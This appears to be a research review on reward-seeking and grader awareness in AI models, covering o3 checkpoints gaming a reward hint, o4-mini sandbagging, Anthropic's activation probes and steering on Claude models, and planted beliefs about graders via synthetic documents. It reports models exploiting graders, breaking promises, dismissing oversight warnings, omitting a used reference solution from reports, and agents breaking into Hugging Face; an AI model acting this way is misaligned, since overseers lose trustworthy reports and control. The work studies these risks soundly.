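Most of these tests give the model several things to reason about at once, including whether the story is real. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* therefore introduces a much simpler environment. The initial hypothesis was that the model was trying to work out whether it was being tested for alignment. But it would often correctly identify an alignment test, reason about it at length and then misbehave anyway, and it seemed more focused on the grader.

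In the toy environment, the instruction asks the model for one kind of number, but a field in the prompt hints that another kind earns reward. One version of the hint gives the reward as the number's remainder after division by 2, so odd numbers earn 1 and even numbers earn 0. The researchers call the share of odd answers the gaming rate. They compared an early checkpoint, a late one and the finished o3.

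The late checkpoint consistently gamed more than both the early one and the finished model, which had been through alignment training. The wording of the instruction greatly changed the rates but not that ordering.

To test whether the model would follow any hint in plain sight, whatever it said, the researchers renamed the field. The model followed it increasingly often as training went on when they called it "score" or "grade", but not when they called it "cost", "loss" or "evaluation". The model was therefore responding to the meaning of the field and not just to its presence.

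They then made the hint hard to read by writing it in brainfuck, a programming language with only eight commands, where printing even a short phrase can take hundreds of symbols. By the end of capability training, the model could work through the symbols in its chain of thought, recover the hint and follow it. The early checkpoint may have been unable to decode the hint, so this comparison doesn't separate ability from inclination. Still, decoding takes a lot of reasoning, and the later model could have skipped it and obeyed the instruction.

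Stronger prohibitions reduced the gaming but did not end it. The researchers told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and then, with increasing emphasis, that they did not want it to, but the late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. They then added that a certain percentage of responses would be checked against the user's instructions. The model took some account of the percentage, but sometimes followed the hint even when a check was almost certain. Finally, they told it that a person would read its reasoning whenever it violated the instructions. In some attempts, it reasoned that the dataset was too large for anyone to review and that the warning was meant to scare it.

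An impersonal scoring rule that conflicts with the task would separate reward-seeking from a wish to please, and these variants come close to that test. A model that only wanted to please its user should stop once the user has clearly said no. The late checkpoint didn't always stop, so a wish to please probably isn't the whole explanation. But a model that suspects a game behind every prompt can read the prohibition as part of the game. The researchers also warn against taking the prompts at face value, because telling the model that odd numbers will lead to shutdown doesn't make it believe this. The model typically considered nearly every possible interpretation several times. The researchers say the gaming rate measures which interpretation the model leans towards and how this changes with training.

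The results started an argument about what kind of reward-seeker the model was. One commenter thought that only a model that cares about reward in the present episode would cheat so blatantly, because a schemer would avoid giving itself away. A reply, which seems to come from one of the researchers, argued that capability training had never penalised the model for looking bad, so it had no reason to think that exposure would harm it. The reply added that the model might have judged, correctly, that cheating in a toy problem would not lead anyone to retrain it heavily. The same writer doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a long-term goal, since it wasn't capable of long tasks, but thought that nobody could tell from its behaviour what its ultimate goal was. The use claim doesn't depend on which kind of reward-seeker the model was, because both kinds use what they know about the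 grader.

### How far one run can carry the argument

Nobody outside OpenAI and its research partner can repeat most of this work, because OpenAI has not released the checkpoints and the capability tests are internal. The findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which makes deliberate distortion less likely, but outsiders still can't check whether the monitor made mistakes or whether other stretches of training looked different.

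Comparing an early checkpoint with a late one shows that the model's reasoning changed, but not which part of the training changed it. To attribute the rise to outcome rewards, researchers would need a control, such as a copy of the model that practised on the same tasks but received rewards unrelated to its results, or one that a grader marked on each reasoning step. They have published no such control for o3. The results therefore make the Selection premise more plausible, but something else in the mix of tasks could have caused the rise.

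There are hints that the growth in o3 was not a fluke. Besides the increase in later runs at OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya mention that reasoning about reward grew when models that had already been through safety training received further capability training. The researchers had written a passage for the 2025 paper about one such case, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini that they had first trained against scheming, and later shared it online. After the extra capability training, o4-mini deliberately underperformed on the sandbagging test in 14 of 600 attempts, up from none. Based on another model's classification of the transcripts, reasoning about how to satisfy the evaluation's criteria rose by about 12 percentage points on that test, and by less on average across all tests. In many of the 14 cases, o4-mini seemed to have concluded that the developers wanted a low score. The team cut the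 passage because it had no time to validate the findings properly, so they deserve less weight than the o3 results.

The chain of thought is also a doubtful guide to why the model acted. In some transcripts from the sandbagging test, the model went back and forth about whether a low score would look incompetent or clever, then decided to show its cunning. The researchers tested whether this explained its behavior by removing parts of the scenario, and the results did not clearly support that explanation. In other transcripts, the model claimed to remember losing points for being honest on a similar task, but it may have made up such memories. One of the researchers compared inferring a single coherent motive from a transcript to reading tea leaves.

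Talk about the grader might even be a rationalisation. Capability training may have given the model a strong tendency to complete whatever task it gets. When completing the task means deceiving someone, the model could look for an interpretation that makes the deception acceptable, and "this must be what they reward" fits many situations. In some log-test transcripts, the model decided that the developers must be collecting examples of deception to train a detector. On this account, thoughts about graders became more common because they help the model do what it was already inclined to do. This works best for the alignment tests, where there is something to excuse, and explains ordinary bug fixes less well. Højmark and colleagues call written reasoning a poor tool for systematic measurement, so they tested the same run by changing what its checkpoints believed about graders.

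### Whether metagaming is a coherent category

Another objection concerns what the monitor was counting. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside "the narrative of the scenario". A pseudonymous critic argued in a forum essay that no such boundary exists for a language model. Any capable model will consider where the text it receives came from, because the origin of a text affects what it means. A model also has only the prompt, without the shared rulebook that lets players of a tabletop game agree about what is inside the game.

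The critic imagined two people who write almost identical prompts. One thinks only about the task and would find it creepy if the model reasoned about grading. The other assumes the work will be graded and wants the model to consider what a good job would be. The same thought about the grader is therefore metagaming in the first case but sensible in the second. A model trying to avoid metagaming would have to metagame to tell the cases apart, because it would have to reason about the writer, who is outside the scenario in both.

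The critic's main example was a transcript that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had published. In it, the model had to say whether the text of an ordinary benchmark question was part of a process by which developers oversee the model's behaviour. The late checkpoint reasoned at length about who had written the prompt, what they could have meant and which dataset it came from. The critic found the prompt's wording nearly meaningless and had to look up the dataset's paper to work out the official answer, which is roughly what the model had tried to do from memory.

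Schoen replied that the post does not treat metagaming as a fault. It calls such reasoning widely useful and not harmful in itself, and reports that the model showed no malicious persona. The post included the benchmark transcript to show reasoning too tangled to sort into aligned and misaligned, and Schoen conceded that it should have explained this. Other cases are much clearer, such as when a model working on a capability test decides not to cheat because a monitor might see it, even though the task never mentioned an overseer. Schoen agreed that the definition needs improvement and called the field's current concepts crude. The critic already accepted that models adapt to what they believe graders want, and had found the published transcripts informative.

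The objection shows that a high rate of metagaming shouldn't be treated as misconduct. It also weakens comparisons between tests, because a prompt that leaves more unsaid gives the model more reason to consider what its writer had in mind. It does less to undermine the trend during training, because the early and late checkpoints were given the same scenarios, with the same gaps, and the late ones wrote much more about scoring and oversight. That conclusion depends on the monitor having applied the same standard throughout. Outsiders can't confirm that it did, because the post doesn't include the monitor's instructions, and the model's changing vocabulary would have made a consistent standard harder to apply.

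Two of the findings avoid the problem because they concern actions. In one, the model searches for a grading file, and researchers can identify that search without deciding where the story ends. In the other, a toy environment, the prompt contains both the instruction and the reward, so researchers only have to count how often the model writes each number.

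## Grader awareness that models do not put into words

The o3 results come from one company's training run, and the researchers got most of them by reading what the model wrote. Anthropic has since looked for the same pattern in the written reasoning and internal activations of its Claude models. The activations often suggested that a model was representing a grader in episodes where its text never mentioned one.

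The fullest account is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June. A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, published at release. The two models have the same parameters, but Fable 5 is the public version with extra safeguards, and only a small number of vetted partners can use Mythos 5.

### Reading and changing activations

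While a language model processes a token, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called activations. These carry information about the text so far, including some that never appears in the output. Researchers have several imperfect ways to find out what information the activations carry.

The simplest is a linear probe, which measures how closely the activations point in a chosen direction. To find a direction for grader awareness, Anthropic gave the model the prompt "The Assistant is writing code:" and other versions, one of which added that this was a training episode and that the code would receive a grade for correctness. Subtracting the activations at the end of the plain prompt from those at the end of the longer one gives a vector $v$. If $x$ stands for the activations at some token in a real episode, and $\bar x$ for the average over all the tokens collected, the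 probe's score is

$$s = \frac{(x-\bar x)\cdot v}{\lVert x-\bar x\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A score near 1 means that the token's activations differ from the average in the same way that the longer prompt's activations differ from the plain prompt's. A score near 0 means that the two differences are unrelated.

Two prompts rarely differ in only one respect, so a probe vector built from a pair of them may also capture something else. For example, Anthropic's vector for awareness of being tested also seems to make the model friendlier and more conversational.

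A natural language autoencoder describes a model's activations in words. One part, the activation verbalizer, compresses the activations at a single token into a short English text. Another part tries to rebuild the activations from that text.

Anthropic warns that the verbalizer's phrases are sometimes fabricated, and that even a correct phrase shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that it is acting on the idea. In one test, an automated investigator led Mythos 5 through a ritual for "releasing" its safety dispositions and then asked whether it would consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and ruled out sabotage, but the verbalizer's phrases for the same tokens described it as weighing sabotage. The whole conversation was about the model's autonomy, so the phrases may have reflected only the topic. A coding episode full of test files could likewise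 produce misleading phrases about graders.

Probes and verbalizers only read activations. Steering, which researchers also tried on o3, shifts activations and can show whether a representation affects behaviour. Because shifting them in any direction may disturb a model, researchers repeat the experiment with a meaningless vector, such as the difference between a sentence about a train arriving and one about a train leaving. This control is necessary because when Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, some meaningless vectors changed how often the model misbehaved about as much as the most effective meaningful one did.

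Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, but could not measure grader awareness with them. Its researchers suspect that the right features were missing or that their method of interpreting them was not good enough, because grader awareness combines several simpler ideas.

Different tools for measuring evaluation awareness can give different results. Anthropic measured it in Mythos 5 with probes, the verbalizer and a follow-up question that asked the model how likely it was that it had been in a test. All three gave higher readings on more suspicious scenarios, which suggests that each tracks something real, but the correlations between them were small. On tests built from real work sessions, the probes gave about the same readings as on real work, while the verbalizer and the follow-up question gave much higher ones. The tools may measure different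 kinds of awareness, or some of them may be noisy, and in either case a rate from one tool can't be compared with a rate from another.

### Where Mythos 5 represented its grader

Anthropic applied the verbalizer and the probes to coding environments from its training. It had sorted these environments by their risk of "grader hacking", which means exploiting a model grader to get more reward. The high-risk environments include ones where a model judges how Claude behaves while it codes, in addition to any tests of the code.

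The researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's output in each episode and ran the verbalizer on them. A judge then checked the resulting phrases for grader awareness. In a second pass, a Claude model received the phrases the judge had flagged, the text around those tokens, and a summary of the environment and the episode. It decided whether the episode contained grader awareness that the model had not put into words, and if so, whether that awareness was nominal or exploitative. Nominal awareness means only that the model thinks a grader exists. Exploitative awareness means that the model is considering how the grader will interpret its actions.

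A sample of 50 tokens can miss a brief thought. If a share $f$ of an episode's tokens carry a readable trace of the grader, the sample has a $1-(1-f)^{50}$ chance of containing at least one of them. This is about 92% when $f$ is 5%, 39% when it is 1% and 5% when it is 0.1%, so the method will usually miss a single decisive thought in a long episode. By the same formula, if the verbalizer wrongly reported a grader at one token in 1,000, about 5% of episodes would contain a false alarm for the second pass to catch.

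Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost exclusively there. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the model almost never expressed either kind in its text. Anthropic shows the rates only in charts. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article on a company's blog, reports awareness in about 24% of episodes in high-risk environments, with about 6% exploitative, and in about 3% of episodes in low-risk ones, with about 0.5% exploitative. These are an outside reader's unconfirmed figures, so they are at best a rough guide to the size of the gap.

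The probe results supported the verbalizer's. Probe scores were higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones and, within the high-risk group, higher on the episodes that the verbalizer had marked as aware. The whole pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the verbalizer. But both tools read the same 50 tokens, so both could be responding to some other feature of those episodes, such as a prompt that looks like an exercise.

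The distinction between nominal and exploitative awareness is less reliable. The model that classified the thoughts had read a summary of the environment, and may have been more likely to call a thought exploitative when the summary showed that a judge was scoring the tested model's conduct. The probes can't resolve this, because Anthropic used them only to check whether awareness was present.

If the pattern is real, it fits the formula for the value of knowing the scoring rule, because correct code passes almost any sensible set of tests, while a judge of conduct may apply criteria that the prompt doesn't mention. The high-risk environments may also differ in other ways that suggest grading, and Anthropic did not compare environments that differed only in their graders.

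Mythos 5 sometimes put only part of its reasoning about a grader into words. In one episode, it was working in a code repository whose history contained the finished reference solution, and the task didn't forbid looking at it. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the task was graded and mentioned the reference. It then used the reference and presented this as ordinary good engineering. The verbalizer's output at that point described reasoning that had to look like good practice and not just like "matching the grader". The model's final report to the user mentioned neither the reference nor the history. A person reading the chain of thought would have noticed that the model knew it was being graded, but might have accepted its justification. Anthropic found this episode because a probe for boredom flagged it, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

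### A rise in one model and a level line in the next

Anthropic compared training checkpoints on the verbalizer's two rates and on the rate from a monitor that read the chain of thought. The monitor checked for references to guidelines or instructions that the task didn't contain, as a rough sign of grader awareness. In the high-risk environments, all three rates rose during training, and nominal awareness rose more than exploitative awareness. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the verbalizer did.

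Of the findings from other developers, this is the closest parallel to the o3 results, and it has the same main weakness, the lack of a control run. Anthropic also did the whole analysis on a different version of the model and warns that the final Mythos 5 might give significantly different results. Anthropic is not confident that awareness developed in the same way during the final model's training.

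The successor model did not show the same trend. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 measures only the grader awareness that the model put into words. Another Claude model read full transcripts and marked those in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned about a grader or reward, excluding episodes where the prompt itself mentioned grading. At the start of reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 already reasoned about grading in most of the long agentic coding episodes, in which it works through a task with tools. The rate then stayed roughly constant.

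Episode length could have distorted this comparison, because grader awareness is much more common in long episodes and episode lengths changed during training. The researchers therefore split the episodes at the median length and tracked each half separately. The rate of grader awareness stayed fairly level in both halves, and the same was true for other capability tasks.

Awareness was almost entirely unspoken in June, but in September the model expressed it in most long coding episodes. The difference probably reflects the measurements as much as the models. The June monitor looked for imaginary instructions, a much narrower target than any reasoning about a grader. The environments and the model version also differed. The September result therefore doesn't contradict the June one, but it does rule out a steady rise as a universal feature of this kind of training.

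A flat rate is compatible with the Selection premise if the reasoning was already so common that further reward could hardly increase it. But the rate would also probably stay flat if the reasoning earned no extra reward. Selection is about what training does to the reasoning, so a high rate at the start of reinforcement learning is weak evidence for it. For Mythos 5.1, it is more useful to ask what had made the reasoning so common by then.

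In the September figures, the researchers also compared Mythos 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 on tasks from 16 agentic coding environments where grader awareness was high and the prompts didn't mention graders or hidden tests. The two models put grader awareness into words about equally often. In environments meant to train alignment, Mythos 5.1 did so in only about 5% of episodes at the end of training. Anthropic considers awareness more worrying there, because a model that thinks about an alignment grader may undermine oversight.

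Like o3, Mythos 5.1 often mentioned graders but rarely cheated successfully. In a large family of agentic coding environments, it was rewarded for cheating in about 0.06% of episodes, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Attempts to cheat were much more common. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with the most recent of those models, the detector flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of each model's episodes, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Reasoning about graders may again have been rewarded mostly for honest work, but these figures don't show how often episodes with grader awareness earned more than episodes without it.

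### What happened when Anthropic suppressed the awareness

The steering experiment on Mythos 5 comes closer to testing whether thoughts about graders affect reward. Anthropic built three vectors from prompts that mentioned grading or exploiting a judge, and subtracted each one from the model's activations in a random sample of the high-risk environments. It kept the steering strength low enough that output quality hardly suffered.

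The researchers then measured how often the model flags minor decisions as judgement calls, praises its own conduct, and announces that it is following the user's instructions. All three became less common in the text users see. The model's behavioural reward also fell, and it fell most with the vector most specifically about exploiting a judge.

When Anthropic weakened the model's representation of the grader, the grader gave the model lower scores. Anthropic changed only the activations, so the representation contributed to the model's success rather than merely accompanying it. This supports both Payoff and the use claim, at least for presentation. No comparable evidence exists for o3.

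The result has another possible explanation. Two of the three vectors came from prompts about exploiting a judge, and one of these prompts mentioned a style that does so. Such a vector may contain part of the style itself, and subtracting it would then remove the habits directly without making the model less aware of a grader. This would also explain why the most specific vector had the largest effect. The objection applies less to the third vector, because its prompt mentions only training and grading, not style.

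The steering mainly changed how the model presented its solutions and left their content and its general approach much the same, although the researchers did not measure other effects systematically. They saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. The awareness seems mostly to have led the model to describe its work in ways that could please a judge.

Anthropic distinguishes two ways grader awareness could do harm. It could keep the behaviour that training rewards from carrying over to real use, or it could give a model a general tendency to exploit the criteria by which others judge its success. The steering experiment provides evidence about the first. Anthropic mentions a way to test the second, which is to steer a model towards grader awareness and see whether it cheats more, but did not report doing so. It argues that a general tendency to exploit criteria should have shown up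 in its alignment tests, but concedes that this would not hold if the tests were unrealistic or the model recognised them as tests. This exception is substantial because Anthropic found high rates of evaluation awareness in those same tests.

Overall, Anthropic sees no reason to think this grader awareness is seriously harming the model's alignment, but it recommends monitoring it. It did not change its training process in direct response. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, but it attributed the change to incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, not to grader awareness.

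### Training compared with real use

Anthropic also ran the verbalizer on its employees' coding sessions with Mythos 5 and found little grader awareness. This counts against the strongest version of the carry-over claim, that a model trained with graders remains aware of them wherever it is used. Mythos 5 seems to have been aware of graders mainly when something in its surroundings suggested one.

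To find out what that something was, the researchers made training prompts look more like real use by rewriting the user's request to be more realistic and replacing parts of the surrounding software set-up with those from a deployed product. The model then showed fewer of the three presentation habits and earned less reward, but its grader awareness fell only modestly.

This result complicates the explanation from steering. If the habits depended entirely on grader awareness, they should have declined only about as much as the awareness did. Anthropic concludes that other features of the prompts affect the habits too. The result also does not establish what separates training from deployment in the model's activations. Perhaps the difference comes from the tasks themselves, since a well-defined coding problem still looks like an exercise after someone rewrites the request. Or the rewritten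 prompts may not have been realistic enough.

In this case little was at stake, because nobody particularly wants a model to announce that it is following instructions. The same mechanism would be more serious if developers were training a model to report its own mistakes. The model might learn to report them when it internally represents a grader, and report them less often to users. Anthropic did not test such a case.

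### Two developers with similar methods

In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also described a tendency to reason about how its outputs would be graded, though this appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads activations detected grader awareness in about 5% of the training episodes sampled for that model. The figure isn't directly comparable with those for Mythos 5, because the share depends heavily on which environments researchers sample.

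Højmark and colleagues cite reports of frontier models reasoning explicitly about what a grader wants without special prompting. These include METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6, one of OpenAI's newer models, and OpenAI's own preview system card for it. METR is an outside organisation, so its report is a useful check on OpenAI's. But Højmark and colleagues give no rates for GPT-5.6, so their summary supports only the claim that such reasoning occurs, and doesn't show whether it has become more common.

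Together with the o3 results, these results make it hard to dismiss grader awareness as an accident of one training run or one company. The evidence is stronger because Apollo Research and OpenAI relied mainly on a monitor that reads text, while Anthropic also used tools that read activations, and the two kinds of tool have different weaknesses. However, Anthropic's many measurements are less independent than they might appear, because Claude models did much of the judging and may share blind spots with the Claude models they judged.

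Convergence is a claim about why a pattern arises, so finding the same pattern at two companies isn't enough to establish it. OpenAI and Anthropic both start from models trained on a great deal of public text about AI training, and both then reward them heavily for coding. Anything their training methods share could cause the pattern, so the second company adds much less evidence than it would if it trained its models very differently. The trend also differs between the two companies' results, since awareness rose in o3 and in the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic studied but stayed level in Mythos 5.1.

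The evidence also concerns awareness more than motive. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's findings as consistent with the trend they measured in o3, but point out that the findings do not directly measure reward-seeking. Anthropic could measure it directly by giving copies of a Claude checkpoint opposite beliefs about what its grader rewards. A stronger test of convergence would be to train copies of one pretrained model with different kinds of grader, such as exact answer checkers, hidden tests and judging models, then use the same detector on all of them. If outcome-based training produces grader awareness because that awareness raises reward, it should grow most in the copies that have to guess the most about what their graders reward.

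## A general aim or a collection of habits

Giving copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader is also the most direct test of the Generality premise, which holds that the reasoning that training strengthens will extend to new tasks and graders. A model could earn the same reward through one flexible tendency to satisfy whatever grader it faces, or through hundreds of separate habits that each worked on some tasks. Turner objects that training gives a system no particular reason to have reward as its goal, which makes habits the safer guess. The model's behavior should change with its beliefs about the grader only if it has the flexible tendency. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training and on several open models.

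### Planting a belief about the grader

The researchers needed models to believe some odd things, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a certain way of writing loops. A model that reads this in a prompt may disbelieve it or take it for a test. In one transcript the researchers picked out, a model sided with the user because it thought graders would reward that choice. In another, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between user and grader as a test and wrote its code in the user's style. From the answers alone, both models would appear to put users first.

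The researchers therefore used synthetic document finetuning, in which a language model writes thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers that treat a false claim as true. The model under study then learns to predict this text, as it did in pretraining. In earlier work that the researchers cite, beliefs planted this way carried over to indirectly related tasks and persisted under hostile questioning.

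The documents describe what somebody prefers but never show an AI system acting on the preference, because a model that read such examples might simply imitate them. They cover three choices in Python style that have no right answer: whether to build a list with a comprehension (a compact expression) or an explicit loop, whether to use single or double quotation marks, and whether code should handle errors and carry on or stop at once.

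In preliminary experiments, the researchers planted one preference at a time, and the method failed. In models they had trained to please a particular authority, style shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. The models' reasoning showed why. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and so used comprehensions. The same problem would affect any test of o3, since a model that learns graders like comprehensions may infer that users like them too, and write them for the users' sake.

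The contrastive version of the method prevents this inference by setting two authorities against each other. The researchers finetune two copies of the same checkpoint. The first copy's documents describe a grader that rewards comprehensions and users who prefer loops, and the second copy's documents describe the reverse. Each copy trains on about 20 million tokens, half for each authority, with the halves matched in number of documents, structure and tone. Both copies then write code for the same tasks. Other pairs of copies replace the users with OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law, the "Digital Code Clarity Act". The law serves as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code.

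### The grader gap

Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the opposing authority, $f$ a feature such as comprehensions, and $\neg f$ its alternative. $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is the share of programs with feature $f$ that a copy writes after learning that the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers $\neg f$. The grader gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its programs and the second in 40%, a gap of 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero if neither the grader's nor users' preferences affected the model, and negative if the model followed users' preferences instead. Subtracting the two rates also removes the effect of any general tendency to use comprehensions, which both copies share.

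Percentage points understate a change when nearly every program already has the feature. For their main results, the researchers therefore compare log-odds:

$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two rates from the first formula. Rates of 70% and 40% give a gap of 1.25. Rates of 99% and 95% are only 4 points apart but give a gap of 1.65, because their odds differ by a factor of about 5.2, compared with 3.5 in the first case.

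Each gap compares two authorities. If training equally increased a model's tendency to please graders, users and developers, none of the gaps would change. The method can therefore show that the grader has gained influence relative to the others, but it can't measure the grader's absolute influence on the model.

### What changed during o3's training

The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style features, six pairings of authorities and both directions of preference. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets pose a moral problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but here the researchers scored only the style of the code.

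The average gap rose from the early to the late checkpoints in all three pairings that included the grader, and the estimated probability of a rise was 1.000 in each. The gaps between the other authorities stayed comparatively flat and, according to Højmark and colleagues' blog post, near zero.

Fixed habits can't explain these gaps. The researchers invented the preferences for the experiment and reversed them between copies, so no earlier reward could have taught the model which style to use in each copy. Training must have taught it something more general, such as acting on what it believes graders like.

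Later checkpoints might also have learned the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer. The flat gaps between other authorities don't rule this out, because better recall would have widened only the grader's gaps if the model had always preferred the grader and been indifferent between everyone else. The researchers examined both possibilities separately, along with several others, and concluded that none adequately explained the rise.

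The rise was also uneven: clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but smaller and less certain on tasks with an ethical dilemma and on programming exercises from a public benchmark, where some changes were slightly negative. The researchers don't know why. Models may think less about graders on those tasks, or they may have recalled the documents less often. A tendency that applied to every task should have grown on all of them, so the weak results count somewhat against the broadest version of Generality, unless poor recall hid the effect.

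Changing a model's beliefs also reveals behaviour that a monitor reading the chain of thought would miss. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of attempts but took a final action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least some attempts, the model aimed its action at the grader without mentioning graders.

### Honesty that depended on the grader

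After planting beliefs about quotation marks, the researchers planted more serious ones about honesty and task completion. One set of documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. In the other set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership demands completing tasks at any cost. In the test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't complete its coding task without that tool.

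The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise. The log-odds gaps are calculated by applying the formula above to those rates.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise nearly 87% of the time before it had seen the documents. Learning that graders reward completion therefore changed little, while learning that they reward honesty almost stopped the promise-breaking. This suggests that the late checkpoint was already acting as though graders reward completion, which was probably a fair summary of its training. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that so much text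 about honesty made both copies more honest in general.

The copy that broke its promise only 9% of the time is in some ways the more worrying. According to its documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done, so its honesty also went against what it believed its developers wanted. An evaluator who tested only this copy would have found a mostly honest model and had no reason to suspect that its honesty depended on a belief about graders.

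In one transcript the researchers selected, the late checkpoint recalled from the documents that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that keeping its word would make the unit tests fail, and that a grader would mark this as a fail. It made the promise and used the tool anyway. A habit of promise-breaking wouldn't need this reasoning, though one selected transcript can't show how often the model reasoned this way.

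On the log falsification test too, beliefs about the grader made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one. Both tests push the model towards dishonesty, and the documents described situations much like the promise test, so the results don't show that the model's honesty in ordinary conversation depends on graders. The researchers did not repeat the experiment on the finished o3, which had been through safety training.

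### Checking the method on models with known aims

Nobody knows in advance which authority a real model favours, so the researchers also built models that favoured a known one. They told gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and kept the attempts in which its final action matched the assigned authority's wishes. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning to remove any trace of the instruction, and used the results to finetune a separate copy for each authority.

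On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three models. For example, the version trained to please graders favoured the grader over users by 81 points in its use of comprehensions. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on average. The researchers think that this version had not learned its role well, and that it started at a disadvantage because the unmodified gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. The method did show that training had moved it towards users, but the method itself may still be biased towards the grader. A constant bias would make a single gap hard to interpret, but it wouldn't produce a gap that grows from one checkpoint to the next.

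A more independent check used two open models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack on coding tasks. The researchers measured how strongly each model sided with the grader over comprehensions, averaged across the three opponents. Training to hack raised the gap from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. This is consistent with Redwood's earlier judgment that the Kimi model had learned the hacking less thoroughly.

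The invented documents never mention the hacks that these models had learned. A model that had learned only specific hacks would have had no reason to change how it builds lists, so training on hacks seems to have made both models more responsive to graders in general. However, the size of the effect varied greatly, and a developer who catches a model hacking shouldn't assume that it seeks reward more broadly. The unmodified models also differed, with one released model favouring the grader by 33 points and another by only 2, which counts against the claim that such a tendency is convergent.

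Apollo Research has published the documents, so outsiders can repeat the experiment on open models, which they can't do with o3's checkpoints. The researchers searched the models' output and found no clear case of a model doubting a planted belief. But one researcher expects more capable models to notice when an invented fact doesn't fit with everything else they know, so the method may not work for long.

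### Habits that outlast their reward

In the same forum essay, the pseudonymous critic of the metagaming category argued that reinforcement learning produces two tendencies: flexible reward-pursuit, in which a model adapts to graders, and reward-instilled reflexes. The critic distinguished them by how the model responds to new evidence in the conversation. A model pursuing reward will try something else when it learns that its method no longer works, while a model acting on reflex will keep using the same method.

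The main example is the stock phrases that many people find irritating in chatbots, such as claims to be honest. A judging model may once have rewarded these phrases because its designers expected users to like them. According to the critic, a user can convince Claude Fable 5 that they dislike the phrases, and the model can accurately explain why, but it will still find it very hard to stop using them. If it were trying to please the user, or to persuade a judge that the user was pleased, it should stop.

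The critic also imagined what a reflex would look like in hacking. If every sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) used in training had the same flaw, and exploiting it always raised the score, the model might learn to type one particular command at the start of every session and keep typing it on customers' machines, where it does nothing. This would be a nuisance, but such a model could never break out of an unfamiliar system, because it would have to notice why an attempt had failed and change its approach.

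Real models sometimes work this way. According to Højmark and colleagues, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's secret tests, and that its detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had tested on the same software set-up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how their scorer worked.

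Yet the critic uses GPT-5.6 Sol nearly every day and can't recall it cheating. Much of this use is conversation about software design, where there is no hidden answer to find. The critic argued that if the model pursued reward in every context, it would waste enormous effort looking for graders that don't exist and would hardly be worth paying for. The critic therefore suspects that whether the model pursues reward flexibly depends on whether a situation looks graded, and that nearly all the side effects of reinforcement learning in everyday use are reflexes. Anthropic found little grader awareness in its employees' coding sessions, which fits this view.

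The critic also described an informal comparison. When Claude models had to raise a numerical score, they found answers that scored well but missed the point of the task. When the critic removed the score and gave them the judge's rubric as a description of what was wanted, their answers came much closer to what was intended. The critic hadn't studied this systematically, but a researcher could easily test it by giving the same task and rubric to many copies of a model and showing a score to only half of them.

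### What the dispute came down to

Schoen, who worked on both the metagaming analysis and the contrastive experiment, replied that evidence from many models increasingly contradicts the idea that they have only a collection of habits. Schoen also thought the critic relied too heavily on personal experience, because other people regularly see models reward hack in ordinary coding work.

The critic had also been struck that reinforcement learning made models better at software design, a task without automatic tests, without making them ruthless at it. Schoen replied that AI companies probably do grade design work, using judging models and rubrics that other models write. If so, a grader may have rewarded the good behaviour directly, and it didn't have to carry over from other tasks.

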